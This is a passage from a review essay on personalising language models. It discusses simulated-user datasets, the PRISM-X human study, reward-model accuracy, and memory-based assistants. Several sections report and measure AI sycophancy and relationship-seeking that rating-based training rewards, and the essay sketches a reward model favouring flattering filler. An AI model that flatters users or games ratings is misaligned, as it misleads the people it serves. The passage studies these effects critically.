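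Methods differed by up to 36% where users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, every method except the one that used the prompt did about as well as the pooled model. Li and colleagues' loss function performed best on all three datasets, up to 6% better than separate models, which came second. The datasets contain 53,000 to 333,000 samples for at most eight users, which helped the separate models and makes the study more informative about differing tastes than about scarce feedback.

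The researchers attribute the pattern to "room for personalization", the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a person's choices and how consistently that person chooses. In PersonalLLM, one user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences, but the pooled model did not. Li and colleagues' loss only partly succeeded, perhaps because half of its purpose is to fit the generic user.

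The researchers also took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its performance on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% when the preferences came from P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, where users disagreed more, but hardly changed when they came from TL;DR.

Both datasets with large gains contain simulated users, and the only dataset with real people shows almost no gain. However, Park and colleagues found a significant advantage for group models among workers they selected from TL;DR in the same way, so the possible gain may be small rather than zero. Five workers who summarise Reddit posts are also a poor sample of what people want from an assistant.

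### Building diverse users from reward models

Simulated users are only as diverse as their designers make them. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted more variety than researchers usually get by asking a language model to play people of different ages or professions. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong language models answer each one. Ten existing reward models scored all the answers. Each simulated user's reward is then a weighted sum of the ten scores:

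r_u(x, y) = w₁ · score₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ · score₁₀(x, y).

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers draw them at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting α controls how much users differ. Each weight averages 0.1 at every α, but its standard deviation changes. When α is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.29 and most users nearly match one of the reward models. When α is 10, it is 0.03 and all users are close to the average.

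With 1,000 users and low settings of α, one answer won a majority of votes on about half of the prompts. When a reward model simulated 1,000 written personas instead, one answer won a majority on close to 90% of prompts. Among the users, at least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts, compared with 30% for the personas.

This makes PersonalLLM a demanding test, but it can't show how much people differ, because the designer chooses α. The pattern of differences is also assumed. Every user is a point in a space of at most ten dimensions, which favours methods based on shared dimensions and excludes any taste that none of the ten reward models captures. If all ten models score one answer above another, every simulated user prefers that answer too, because no weight can be negative.

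The ten models were also chosen for strong performance on the same benchmark, RewardBench, so some of their disagreements may reflect errors rather than differences in taste. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble people. They compare the dataset to ImageNet, a collection of labelled images whose tasks were unrealistic but hard enough that progress on them carried over to real uses.

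### Telling disagreement from inconsistency

Simulated users of this kind also choose with perfect consistency, which real people don't. Real people's inconsistency makes the TL;DR figures hard to interpret. Suppose five workers have identical tastes, agree on half of all pairs, and choose at random on the other half because the summaries seem equally good. At least one worker would dissent on 47% of pairs, at least two would on 31%, and each worker would agree with the majority 84% of the time. The actual figures are 49%, 27% and 81–87%. These workers may well differ in taste, but this table can't establish that they do.

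Asking the same people again would help separate differences between people from careless choices. For a single pair of responses, let p_u be the chance that user u picks the first one. The chance that one person gives the same answer twice, minus the chance that two different people agree, is twice the variance of p_u across people. If everyone has the same p_u, the difference is zero, however carelessly they choose. The table extends the earlier example in which people choose between A and B twice.

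| Population | Same person agrees with own earlier answer | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Half Anas, half Bens | 72% | 50% |
| Half Anas, half Bens, clicking at random a fifth of the time | 64% | 50% |
| Only Anas | 72% | 72% |
| Identical people with no preference | 50% | 50% |

To measure how much people differ, a study needs several people to judge the same pairs of responses and each person to judge some pairs twice. TL;DR, as Dong and colleagues used it, has several people judging the same pairs but no measure of each person's consistency, which they recorded as a question mark. PRISM doesn't have several people judging the same pairs. The second judgement should come late enough that people don't remember their first answer. It should also show the two responses in the opposite order, because someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise look consistent.

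Eldagla and colleagues compare a person's own weights with somebody else's, which doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice or different people to answer the same questions. Random clicking can't produce a lasting advantage for a person's own weights, so a clear advantage would be good evidence of individual tastes. Finding no advantage is weaker evidence that tastes are alike, because there may be too little data or the model may be unable to represent the tastes in question.

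Repeated answers would also show how much personalisation could still improve predictions. If people repeat a share a of their choices, and their two answers are independent, a perfect model of each person would predict between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2 of them. The upper limit applies when all choices are equally clear, and the lower one when people are certain about some pairs and equally likely to choose either answer on the rest. On Community Alignment, the common part predicts about 67% of choices. If those users would repeat only 60% of their choices, a perfect model would be at most 72% accurate, so personalisation could add no more than about five points. If they would repeat 90%, a perfect model would be at least 90% accurate, so personalisation could add more than 20 points.

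## Do the gains hold with real people?

Predicting someone's choices is useful only if the system then writes responses that person likes better, and few studies ask the person whether it does. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used datasets of synthetic users and 17 used language models as judges, but only two ran studies with a system's actual users.

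PRISM-X is the most thorough test with real people so far. Kirk and colleagues trained models on the PRISM ratings, then brought back 530 participants from 52 countries to judge models fitted to their own feedback.

### A blind comparison of four models

The participants returned in September 2025, almost two years after rating responses for PRISM. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

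- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, as Meta released it.
- For the pooled model, the researchers trained the same Llama further with DPO, on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- For the personalised model, they used the same ratings with P-DPO, which gives each user a learned list of numbers that the model reads before the prompt.
- The prompted model was Llama with no further training but with a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers varied the model's size (8B or 70B) and the description, which gave either demographic details alone or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's conversations, ratings and stated preferences.

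Participants completed four rounds of conversations, one each about anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not covered. In each round, they wrote an opening prompt and picked the best of the four models' responses. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription, up to $10.

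In the table, the odds compare how often participants picked a model's first response with how often they picked the generic model's. Ratings and prices are differences from the generic model's, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Picked for first response | Odds against generic | Rating | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) | +$0.43 |
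| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) | −$0.22 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped, including in the conversations about wellbeing. But pooled training alone achieved three-quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. When participants picked one of these two models' first responses, they picked the personalised one about 53% of the time. That lead is borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correcting for multiple comparisons). After the full conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first, but they did differ on the finer rating scale, by about 1.5 points out of 100.

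Length explains much of the prompted model's poor result, which would otherwise count against the view that users should say what they want. Its first responses averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained ones. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57, so being 44 characters shorter than the generic response would by itself multiply the odds by about 0.82. The actual figure was 0.80. Kirk and colleagues also warn that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts. The richer description received an average rating of 59, compared with 52 for demographic details alone and 65 for the personalised model.

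Participants rated methods that rely on explicit judgements or stated wishes as more acceptable (74 out of 100 on average) than methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits (53). When asked which response felt most personalised to them, they picked their favourite in 79.4% of trials. The generic model beat the prompted one on this question too, even though the prompted model had information about them, so people may call an answer personal when they like it.

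Length also matters for the trained models. By the same calculation, responses 49 characters longer than the generic model's have odds of about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage. When the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one on all three main measures, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. They take this as a sign that individual tailoring does more than lengthen the text.

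That may be right, but a lead over the generic model is weak evidence for it, because the personalised model had also learned from everyone else's ratings. It also had a different training objective from the pooled model. A fifth model, the personalised one with somebody else's numbers in place of the participant's own, could have separated these effects. Eldagla and colleagues made that kind of swap when predicting PRISM choices, and found that other people's weights worked as well as the person's own.

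### Why personal training added so little

The personal feedback was old and covered very short answers from 2023 models. Most participants still endorsed the instructions they had written that year, but they may now judge particular responses differently after using assistants more. There was also little personal feedback, so any method had to rely heavily on other people's preferences.

The model's size may also have mattered. If an 8B model has learned only a few likely causes of Ben's blood test result, it can't give him the precise answer he wants, however accurately it estimates his weights. The choice of P-DPO seems less likely to have mattered. When Cai and colleagues compared several personalised methods on PRISM, the best predicted less than one percentage point more of new users' choices than a pooled model did. A different method would probably have gained little from the same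 ratings.

Another possibility is the one behind the case for pooling, that a shared model already suits most people reasonably well.

Careless answers would have lowered the measured preference only slightly. If participants had picked at random a fifth of the time, a true preference of 53.4% for the personalised model over the pooled one would have appeared as 52.7%.

However, a small average could hide large benefits for a few people. If a tenth of participants preferred the personalised model 80% of the time and everyone else was indifferent, the overall figure would again be 53%. With only four trials per person, it is hard to identify any such people. Collecting different amounts of fresh feedback from new participants would help distinguish these explanations. More feedback should steadily widen the personalised model's margin if the original ratings were too old or too scarce, but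 barely widen it if people mostly want the same things.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details, self-described values and instructions for an AI system. In one version, GPT-4o read and ranked the real participant's four conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same broad subjects and ranked those.

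The models' estimated popularity with simulated users had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with their popularity with people. But there were only four models, and the gap between the trained and untrained ones was wide enough to produce a high correlation almost by itself. People preferred the personalised model to the pooled one, which is the comparison that matters most for personalisation, but the version of the simulation that was given the real conversations ranked the two the other way round.

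GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. The table compares its rankings with the participants' own. For reference, the third row shows how well the participants' rankings matched their own ratings of the same conversations.

| What was compared with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
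| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |
| Random ranking | 25% | 50% |

The right-hand column follows from Kendall's tau, which the researchers report as 0.22, 0.11 and 0.57. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

A simulator can get the averages right while misjudging individuals, because some errors cancel out. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2% of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. The researchers had shuffled the positions, so the bias helped every model equally and the overall order did not change, but many individual rankings depended on where a model appeared. A simulator that ignored its instructions and always picked what most people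 like would also recover the overall order, even though its choices would reflect nothing specific to Ben.

The simulated users also favoured familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income or remote work, while real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. The simulated users' conversations were more alike than those of real participants, especially on emotional wellbeing. On a 10-point scale for naturalness, people's messages averaged 7.28 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.27. GPT-4o's messages also included more unprompted detail about its supposed values and experiences, which gives a personalised system clues that real users often leave out.

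These findings weaken much of the evidence for shared dimensions and meta-learning. PReF's PRISM tests, FaST's two datasets and P-RLHF's PRISM results all relied on GPT-4o to simulate users. The simulations may still show that one method can recover a known pattern of tastes better than another, but they are poor evidence that the pattern exists in people. Kirk and colleagues tested a simple and fairly old way of simulating users, and they note that newer simulators, trained specifically to imitate people, may do better.

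### Three steps where personalisation can fail

An assistant with memory has to work out facts about a user from past chats, decide which of them matter for a new request, and use them well in its response. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared language models with human judgement at each step.

To test what models infer about users, the researchers took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and synthetic ones from three personalisation datasets. Llama 3.3 70B inferred attributes of each user from their conversations, and three annotators checked 1,983 of these attributes for 77 users. They found an additional 22% of the attributes problematic when the conversations were real. In over half of the problematic cases, the model had generalised too far, for instance by concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". It also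 mistook the content of a task for information about the user. When one user asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant, the model recorded the applicant's five years in marketing as the user's own.

Many of these mistakes are fixable. The researchers trained a small model on the annotators' judgements to flag doubtful attributes, then asked Llama to revise them. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

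Deciding which attributes were relevant was harder. The researchers paired users' attributes with new prompts and asked three people and five language models whether each attribute should affect the response. The people marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. For example, an untrained 4B model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

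The language models also agreed with one another more than with people. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, averaged 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the annotators, and 0.30 between the two groups. A developer who checks one model's choices with another model could therefore miss a mistake that both make. After reinforcement learning on the annotators' judgements, people agreed with 61% of the attributes that the 4B model selected as relevant, up from 27%.

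To keep the earlier errors out of the writing step, the researchers supplied only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a personalised and a generic response to each prompt, and the annotators compared them on a five-point scale. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalised response equal to or worse than the generic one. On average, they slightly preferred the personalised responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude, but preferred the generic responses from two of the open models.

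Language models judging the same pairs favoured personalisation more than people did. Several open models gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a user's attribute, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", although such mentions made almost no difference to people. The models that included these mentions most in their own responses also favoured them most when judging.

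The researchers then trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. If the scores and ratings both followed a bell curve, such a model would put two responses in the same order as people about 60% of the time. Disagreement among the annotators explains only part of this weak correlation. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another, but averaging three annotators' ratings removes some of the noise, so a model that perfectly captured what the annotators had in common could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with their average.

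A more serious limitation is that the annotators judged responses meant for other people. They could recognise a clumsy mention of machine learning, but they couldn't know whether the WildChat user would have welcomed it. The 54.6% is therefore weaker evidence about users' satisfaction than PRISM-X's results, in which people judged responses meant for them.

### Researchers using a tool built around their own papers

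Balepur and colleagues let users judge the results produced for them in a more demanding task. Their tool, MyScholarQA, writes long reports on scientific literature. It infers a researcher's profile from papers they have chosen and suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a method they use. The researcher can correct the profile and choose among the suggestions before the tool writes the report.

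In automated tests with synthetic users, judges that saw a user's profile preferred the tool's tailored suggestions to generic ones over 90% of the time. The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the tool. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and parts of reports that they evaluated.

The complaints about the rest revealed nine common errors that the automated tests had missed. Profiles often used the wrong technical terms or applied something true of one paper to all of a person's work. Of the suggestions that users disliked, 44% were too narrow and 24% strayed from the question. An automated judge can confirm that a suggestion fits a profile but fail to detect that it would spoil the report.

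The team tested whether language models could predict these complaints. Each test set contained two liked items for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than that, even when given examples and a definition of each error. More training data or better prompts might change this.

The 73% measures satisfaction with a personalised tool, not how much the personalisation helped. A smaller preliminary study offers some evidence on that. Its five participants liked tailored and generic suggestions about equally, but all preferred the tailored report to a generic one. But they had chosen what to include in the tailored report, so its advantage may come from their instructions as much as from the inferred profile.

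### Why an accurate reward model can pick bad responses

Developers often evaluate a personalised reward model by its accuracy on comparisons, which is much cheaper than asking people to judge new responses. *Personalized RewardBench* is one such test. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the user wanted addressed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72.4% of the time for questions about arts and entertainment, 75.9% for lifestyle and 75.5% for society.

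These scores measure personalisation less well than they seem to, because the reward models had no information about the user in the main test. They could score above 50% only if the answers that suited the user also looked better in general. Human raters gave the preferred answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30 to 4.55, although the paper describes the two answers as differing only in personal fit.

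Adding a user's past questions to the input made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. Five reward models fine-tuned on preference data, most of them with personalised methods, scored between 49% and 68%. However, the benchmark has only one question per user, and the researchers had to adapt the methods to it.

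The paper also tests whether accuracy predicts the quality of generated responses. The researchers used six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses and to train a small language model with PPO. Another language model judged the results against each user's list. The reward models' ranking on the benchmark correlated with their ranking by response quality at 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations were higher than those of two older tests, which were between 0.03 and 0.14, and the paper calls its benchmark a "faithful predictor". But with only six models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time.

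*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, 2025) examines the same problem using policy accuracy, which measures how often the scores that steer a language model as it writes rank a user's preferred response above the rejected one. Reward-model accuracy predicted policy accuracy only weakly, with a Kendall's tau between 0.08 and 0.31. At those values, the one of two methods with the more accurate reward model would also have the higher policy accuracy only 54% to 66% of the time. According to Kang's summary of the findings, models without personalisation often did as well as personalised ones or better, both at predicting choices and in response quality.

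The mismatch affects ordinary reward models too. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores did not necessarily produce better language models after reinforcement learning.

One cause is that accuracy is an average over typical pairs of answers, while a system that picks the highest-scoring answer selects extremes. Suppose 2% of a language model's answers to Ana are strings of soothing phrases that she would hate, and her reward model scores these highest but ranks everything else correctly. Such an answer appears in only about 4% of random pairs, so the reward model is 96% accurate. But if the system picks from 16 answers, it will show her one of these strings 28% of the time, and if it picks from 64, 73% of the time. A second reward model that got 10% of pairs wrong, but only when Ana liked both answers almost equally, would serve her much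 better despite being less accurate.

Cai and colleagues warn that personalisation can make this problem worse, because a reward function learned from one person's few judgements is more likely to contain such errors. If every warm answer in Ana's comparisons happened to begin with an apology, her reward model could learn to score apologies highly, and a language model trained on those scores would apologise constantly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that combining several reward models makes these failures less common but doesn't eliminate them.

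The way a system uses the scores can also cause problems. A reward model trained on finished responses may be unreliable for choosing the next word of an unfinished one. And if all 16 candidate answers are equally vague, choosing among them won't produce a precise one, even with perfect knowledge of Ben's weights.

### Squaring these results with PReF's

The studies used different baselines, which account for much of the apparent conflict between PReF's 67% win rate with human volunteers and the other results, which seem less encouraging. For PRISM-X, the table counts only the first-response choices that went to either the personalised model or the model in the fourth column, and gives the personalised model's share.

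| Study | Who judged | Source of personal information | Compared with | Result for personalised responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 28 students and researchers | 15 comparisons in the same session | GPT-4o's default response | Preferred 67% of the time |
| PRISM-X | 530 participants | Ratings from two years earlier | Generic Llama | Preferred 59% of the time |
| PRISM-X | 530 participants | Ratings from two years earlier | Pooled Llama | Preferred 53% of the time |
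| *Re-Centering Humans* | Three annotators, for other people | Attributes inferred from chats | Generic response | Better 45% of the time |

PReF's confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6% includes the 59% win rate that PRISM-X's personalised model achieved against a generic one, so the two studies are compatible on that comparison. In PRISM-X, pooled training alone was enough to beat the generic model about 57% of the time, but PReF's test did not include a pooled model.

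Shenfeld and colleagues consider their result notable because GPT-4o had already learned general human preferences. But GPT-4o's raters may have had different preferences from the volunteers, who were students and researchers at Harvard and MIT. If most of the volunteers liked concise and technical answers, for example, a model trained on their pooled comparisons could also have beaten GPT-4o's default responses.

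There are still good reasons to expect a larger personal benefit in PReF's setting. The feedback was minutes old, the system had chosen its questions to be informative, and GPT-4o is better than an 8B model at rewriting an answer in different ways. The test of UserAlign supports this. Dinner suggestions selected from participants' own comparisons did far better against the default than random ones from the same pool, but the study didn't test whether the pool's most popular suggestion would have done nearly as well. The participants had also already judged the answers on offer, whereas PRISM-X's model had to apply old ratings to new subjects.

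A fair test of PReF would compare responses chosen from the same set of GPT-4o revisions using the volunteer's own weights, another volunteer's weights and a pooled reward model. It would also need more than the 420 comparisons that PReF's volunteers made, because a study needs about 2,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 53% preference rate from 50%.

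## Does satisfying a person's ratings serve that person?

Even a study with thousands of comparisons would show only which responses people prefer shortly after reading them. Suppose Ana asks an assistant whether she can skip the follow-up to her blood test, and it gives her two equally warm answers. In the first, it agrees that she knows her own body best, and in the second, it urges her to go. She picks the first, but a month later she may wish the assistant had changed her mind.

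On one view, Ana's choice is still the best guide to what is good for her. She knows her own circumstances, and a developer who overrules her replaces her judgement with their own. Gârbacea argues that personalisation respects people's right to define their own values, and that a model built for the majority also influences people, by making them more alike. The opposing view is that ratings made within minutes also reward flattery, length and agreement. Kirk and colleagues found that their participants preferred the models trained on PRISM ratings, but they warn that such training could deepen emotional dependence and distort people's expectations of disagreement.

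Ana's regret a month later is as much her own judgement as her choice was, so appealing to her autonomy doesn't settle the question. What a person says they prefer can also conflict with what they do at the time. In PRISM-X, the model that participants said they preferred was the one they talked to first, or most, in only 30–39% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance. A system that learned from attention would therefore learn something different from one that learned from ratings.

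### What a few ratings cannot separate

Suppose Ana, frightened by her result, picks the warmer answer in ten comparisons one evening. She may have a lasting preference for warmth, or she may want somebody to agree that nothing is wrong. If the warmer answer also agreed with her more every time, further comparisons of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, just as they couldn't separate warmth from length.

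Ana's choices can show whether she wants warmth or agreement only in pairs where the two conflict, such as a kind answer that disagrees with her and a blunt one that agrees. Suppose two of her ten pairs are like this. Someone who wants warmth picks the kind answer 73% of the time, and someone who wants agreement picks it 27% of the time. If Ana wants warmth, there is a 53% chance that she picks the kind answer both times. There is a 39% chance that she picks it once, which favours neither explanation, and a 7% chance that she picks the blunt answer both times, which wrongly suggests that she wants agreement.

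A developer with pooled data can collect thousands of such pairs and measure the average size of each effect. With one person's data, the system has to rely on what other people want. That usually reduces error, but it won't correct for the person's tendency to reward agreement if most people share it.

Ana also makes all ten of one evening's comparisons in the same mood, so they reveal little more about how she feels over a year than a single comparison would. Gârbacea replies to the objection that preferences are unstable by distinguishing fairly lasting ones, such as communication style, from ones that should change with the situation, such as risk tolerance. The distinction is sensible, but a system needs feedback from several occasions to distinguish the two.

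### Which traits the ratings rewarded

To see what training on ratings had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each PRISM-X conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits:

- Sycophancy covered excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement.
- Relationship-seeking meant behaving like a companion instead of a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences.
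- Specificity meant giving concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes.
- Opinionatedness meant committing to clear positions instead of hedging.

GPT-5.4 graded a sample of conversations three times and gave nearly the same scores each time, but people might distinguish kindness from flattery differently.

The table compares the two models trained on PRISM (pooled and personalised) with the two that were not (generic and prompted). The middle column shows how much participants' ratings out of 100 rose with each extra unit of a trait, with the other traits held constant. Multiplying that figure by the difference in the trait between the trained and untrained models gives a rough idea of how much the trait contributed to the trained models' higher ratings.

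| Trait | Increase with training | Rating points per unit | Implied gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.0 |

Together these account for 6.0 points of the gap of about 6.9 between the trained and untrained models. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking make up roughly a quarter of that gap. Specificity contributes more than the two combined, and users plausibly benefit from it. So the ratings rewarded some traits that probably serve people and some that may not, and training increased both.

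These associations don't prove that flattery earned the higher ratings. For instance, people may talk longer and more warmly with a model they already like. The increases also look larger because the comparison includes the prompted model, which scored lowest on sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. Even after training, the personalised model's sycophancy was fairly mild, averaging 3.09 out of 10.

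Personal training seems to have added only a little to the sycophancy that pooled training produced. In conversations with at least three user messages, the personalised model's responses scored 0.08 points higher for sycophancy than the pooled model's (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14), after allowing for the previous response and the user's latest message. Because about 39% of one response's score carries over to the next, this difference would settle at around 0.13 points in a long conversation. For relationship-seeking, the difference was 0.03 points and not significant.

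In the same conversations, an extra point of sycophancy in a user's message predicted 0.15 more in the model's reply, and an extra point in the reply predicted 0.06 more in the user's next message. This feedback loop is weak, since an extra point from the user predicts, through the model's reply, less than 0.01 more in the user's next message. But when GPT-4o played the user, the model became less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would miss the loop.

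PRISM-X did not follow participants afterwards, so it shows what AI behaviour people reward but not how that behaviour affects them. For evidence of harm, Kirk and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to behave considerately towards others.

### Profiles, memory and agreement

Most assistants personalise by reading a stored profile or memories, not by training on each user's ratings. This could also encourage agreement, because a model can use Ana's stored opinions to predict what she would like to hear. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, distinguishes three forms of the problem: accepting a false statement by the user, confirming a memory that isn't in the model's records, and endorsing an exaggerated claim about values.

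*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five datasets. GPT-4o wrote 500 user descriptions from randomly chosen traits such as age, education and personality, and the researchers placed these before the prompts. The descriptions made the models match users' feelings more closely, but their effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on role. A model can therefore become more sympathetic without always becoming more willing to agree. The researchers drew each trait independently, which makes some users implausible, and no real person received the responses.

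In Litvak and Liu's test, by contrast, memory made the models less sycophantic. The test used requests for practical advice, where facts about someone's life can give a model reasons to disagree. If the assistant knows that Ana's mother had the condition the blood test checks for, it has a better argument for sending Ana to the follow-up.

Any description of a user might change a model's behaviour, whether or not it fits the person asking. To separate the effect of an accurate profile from the effect of having any profile, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) presents the same request with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different as possible. If the other person's profile increased agreement just as much, the cause would be the presence of a profile rather than information about the user, and telling the model more about Ana would be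 no more dangerous than telling it about anybody else.

### Five days of relationship advice

Experiments on models can't show how people change when they use a personalised assistant repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with 992 participants, who talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. All participants completed a long questionnaire beforehand, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The model received summaries of earlier sessions for the memory group, a description based on the questionnaire for the survey group, and no personal information for the control group.

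The memory and survey groups rated their models as much more personalised than the control group rated theirs, with Cohen's d values of 0.67 and 0.79 respectively. Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the spread in the data, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The study uses only the spread that its statistical models leave unexplained, which tends to make the values larger than usual.

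Most changes occurred in all three groups. Participants' sense of closeness to the model rose by 0.15 points per session (d = 0.19), or about 0.6 points over the four sessions after the first. They also came to see it as more competent (0.15 points per session) and more useful (0.12). Averaged across sessions, the survey group's closeness was 0.06 points above the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.20 to 0.32. Personalisation may have had a small effect, but probably a smaller one than repeated use.

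The researchers attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. That is likely, but every group used the AI, so the study can't separate the effects of exposure from those of discussing a new topic or answering the same questions each day.

The table gives each personalised group's difference from the control group in Cohen's d. Asterisks mark differences with p below 0.05.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
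|---|---|---|
| Closeness, averaged over sessions | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Overall self-reported disclosure | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from the AI | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Accepting plausible suggestions from the AI | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Willingness to take its advice, first session | −0.35* | −0.41* |
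| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23* | −0.16* |

The asterisked results were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. Personalisation made a significant difference in only one of the planned, corrected tests. The survey group ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice, relative to their comfort with chatbots, than the control group did (d = 0.29). The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a model drawing on a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so less like a substitute for people.

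The lower willingness to take advice is also hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a model that seems to know them too soon. But in the first session the memory group's model had no memories yet, and only its instructions differed from the control group's. The survey group's willingness started 0.39 points below the control group's and rose by 0.05 points more per session. At that rate, about half of the gap would have remained on the last day, so the statement that this group "caught up" is too strong.

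Memory may also have led people to reveal more than they realised. The memory group reported disclosing no more than the control group, but a count of personal details in their messages averaged 3.34, compared with 3.04 for the control group. This difference was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.052), but the count grew significantly faster in the memory group over the five days.

These mostly null results fit an earlier randomised trial that Akbulut and colleagues describe, in which access to past chats had no effect on social and emotional health, though it did make people see the AI more as a friend than as a tool. Neither finding shows that models trained on personal ratings are harmless. The Google DeepMind models used facts about people, not their judgements of earlier answers, and the researchers had told all the models to avoid amplifying emotions because a pilot had revealed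 that problem. The study also didn't vary sycophancy, and it was designed to detect effects of about 0.3 or more over five days, not small ones that accumulate over years.

### What may vary from user to user

If ratings are an unreliable guide to some of a person's interests, a developer can limit what those ratings control. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework in which governments and international bodies set outer limits, organisations set narrower ones, and users personalise the model within them. The framework leaves open what those limits should be.

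Gârbacea sorts particular behaviours into three categories.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free to vary | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| May vary with safeguards | Value-laden or emotionally charged topics, vulnerable users |
| Same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

The safeguards include letting users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. Gârbacea also wants systems to show people opposing views, and points out that many users would ask for this because they don't want to be in a filter bubble. A system that shows these users an opposing article is following their wishes, even if they would have rated the article poorly.

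The principle behind the categories is that behaviours should be the same for everyone if they affect other people, and may vary if they mainly affect the user. This protects third parties but doesn't explain why accuracy belongs in the bottom row. If the assistant falsely tells Ana that her blood test is fine, she is the main person it harms. A better reason is that she asked because she wanted to know about her health, and a false answer defeats that purpose however much she enjoys reading it.

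Adapting style to a person's preferences can also cause harm. A system that learns that Ben likes short answers may shorten them by removing a warning about combining two medicines. It should adjust length only if the answer still includes the necessary content.

### Keeping facts the same while style changes

Dong and colleagues found that training on personal preferences can damage safety and reasoning, which everyone needs. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model that changes its style for different social groups but gives them all the same correct answer.

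In their method, eight copies of a model each answer a question for a user from a different group. They then receive feedback on where their answers differ in accuracy, and revise them over up to four rounds. Each response earns a reward of

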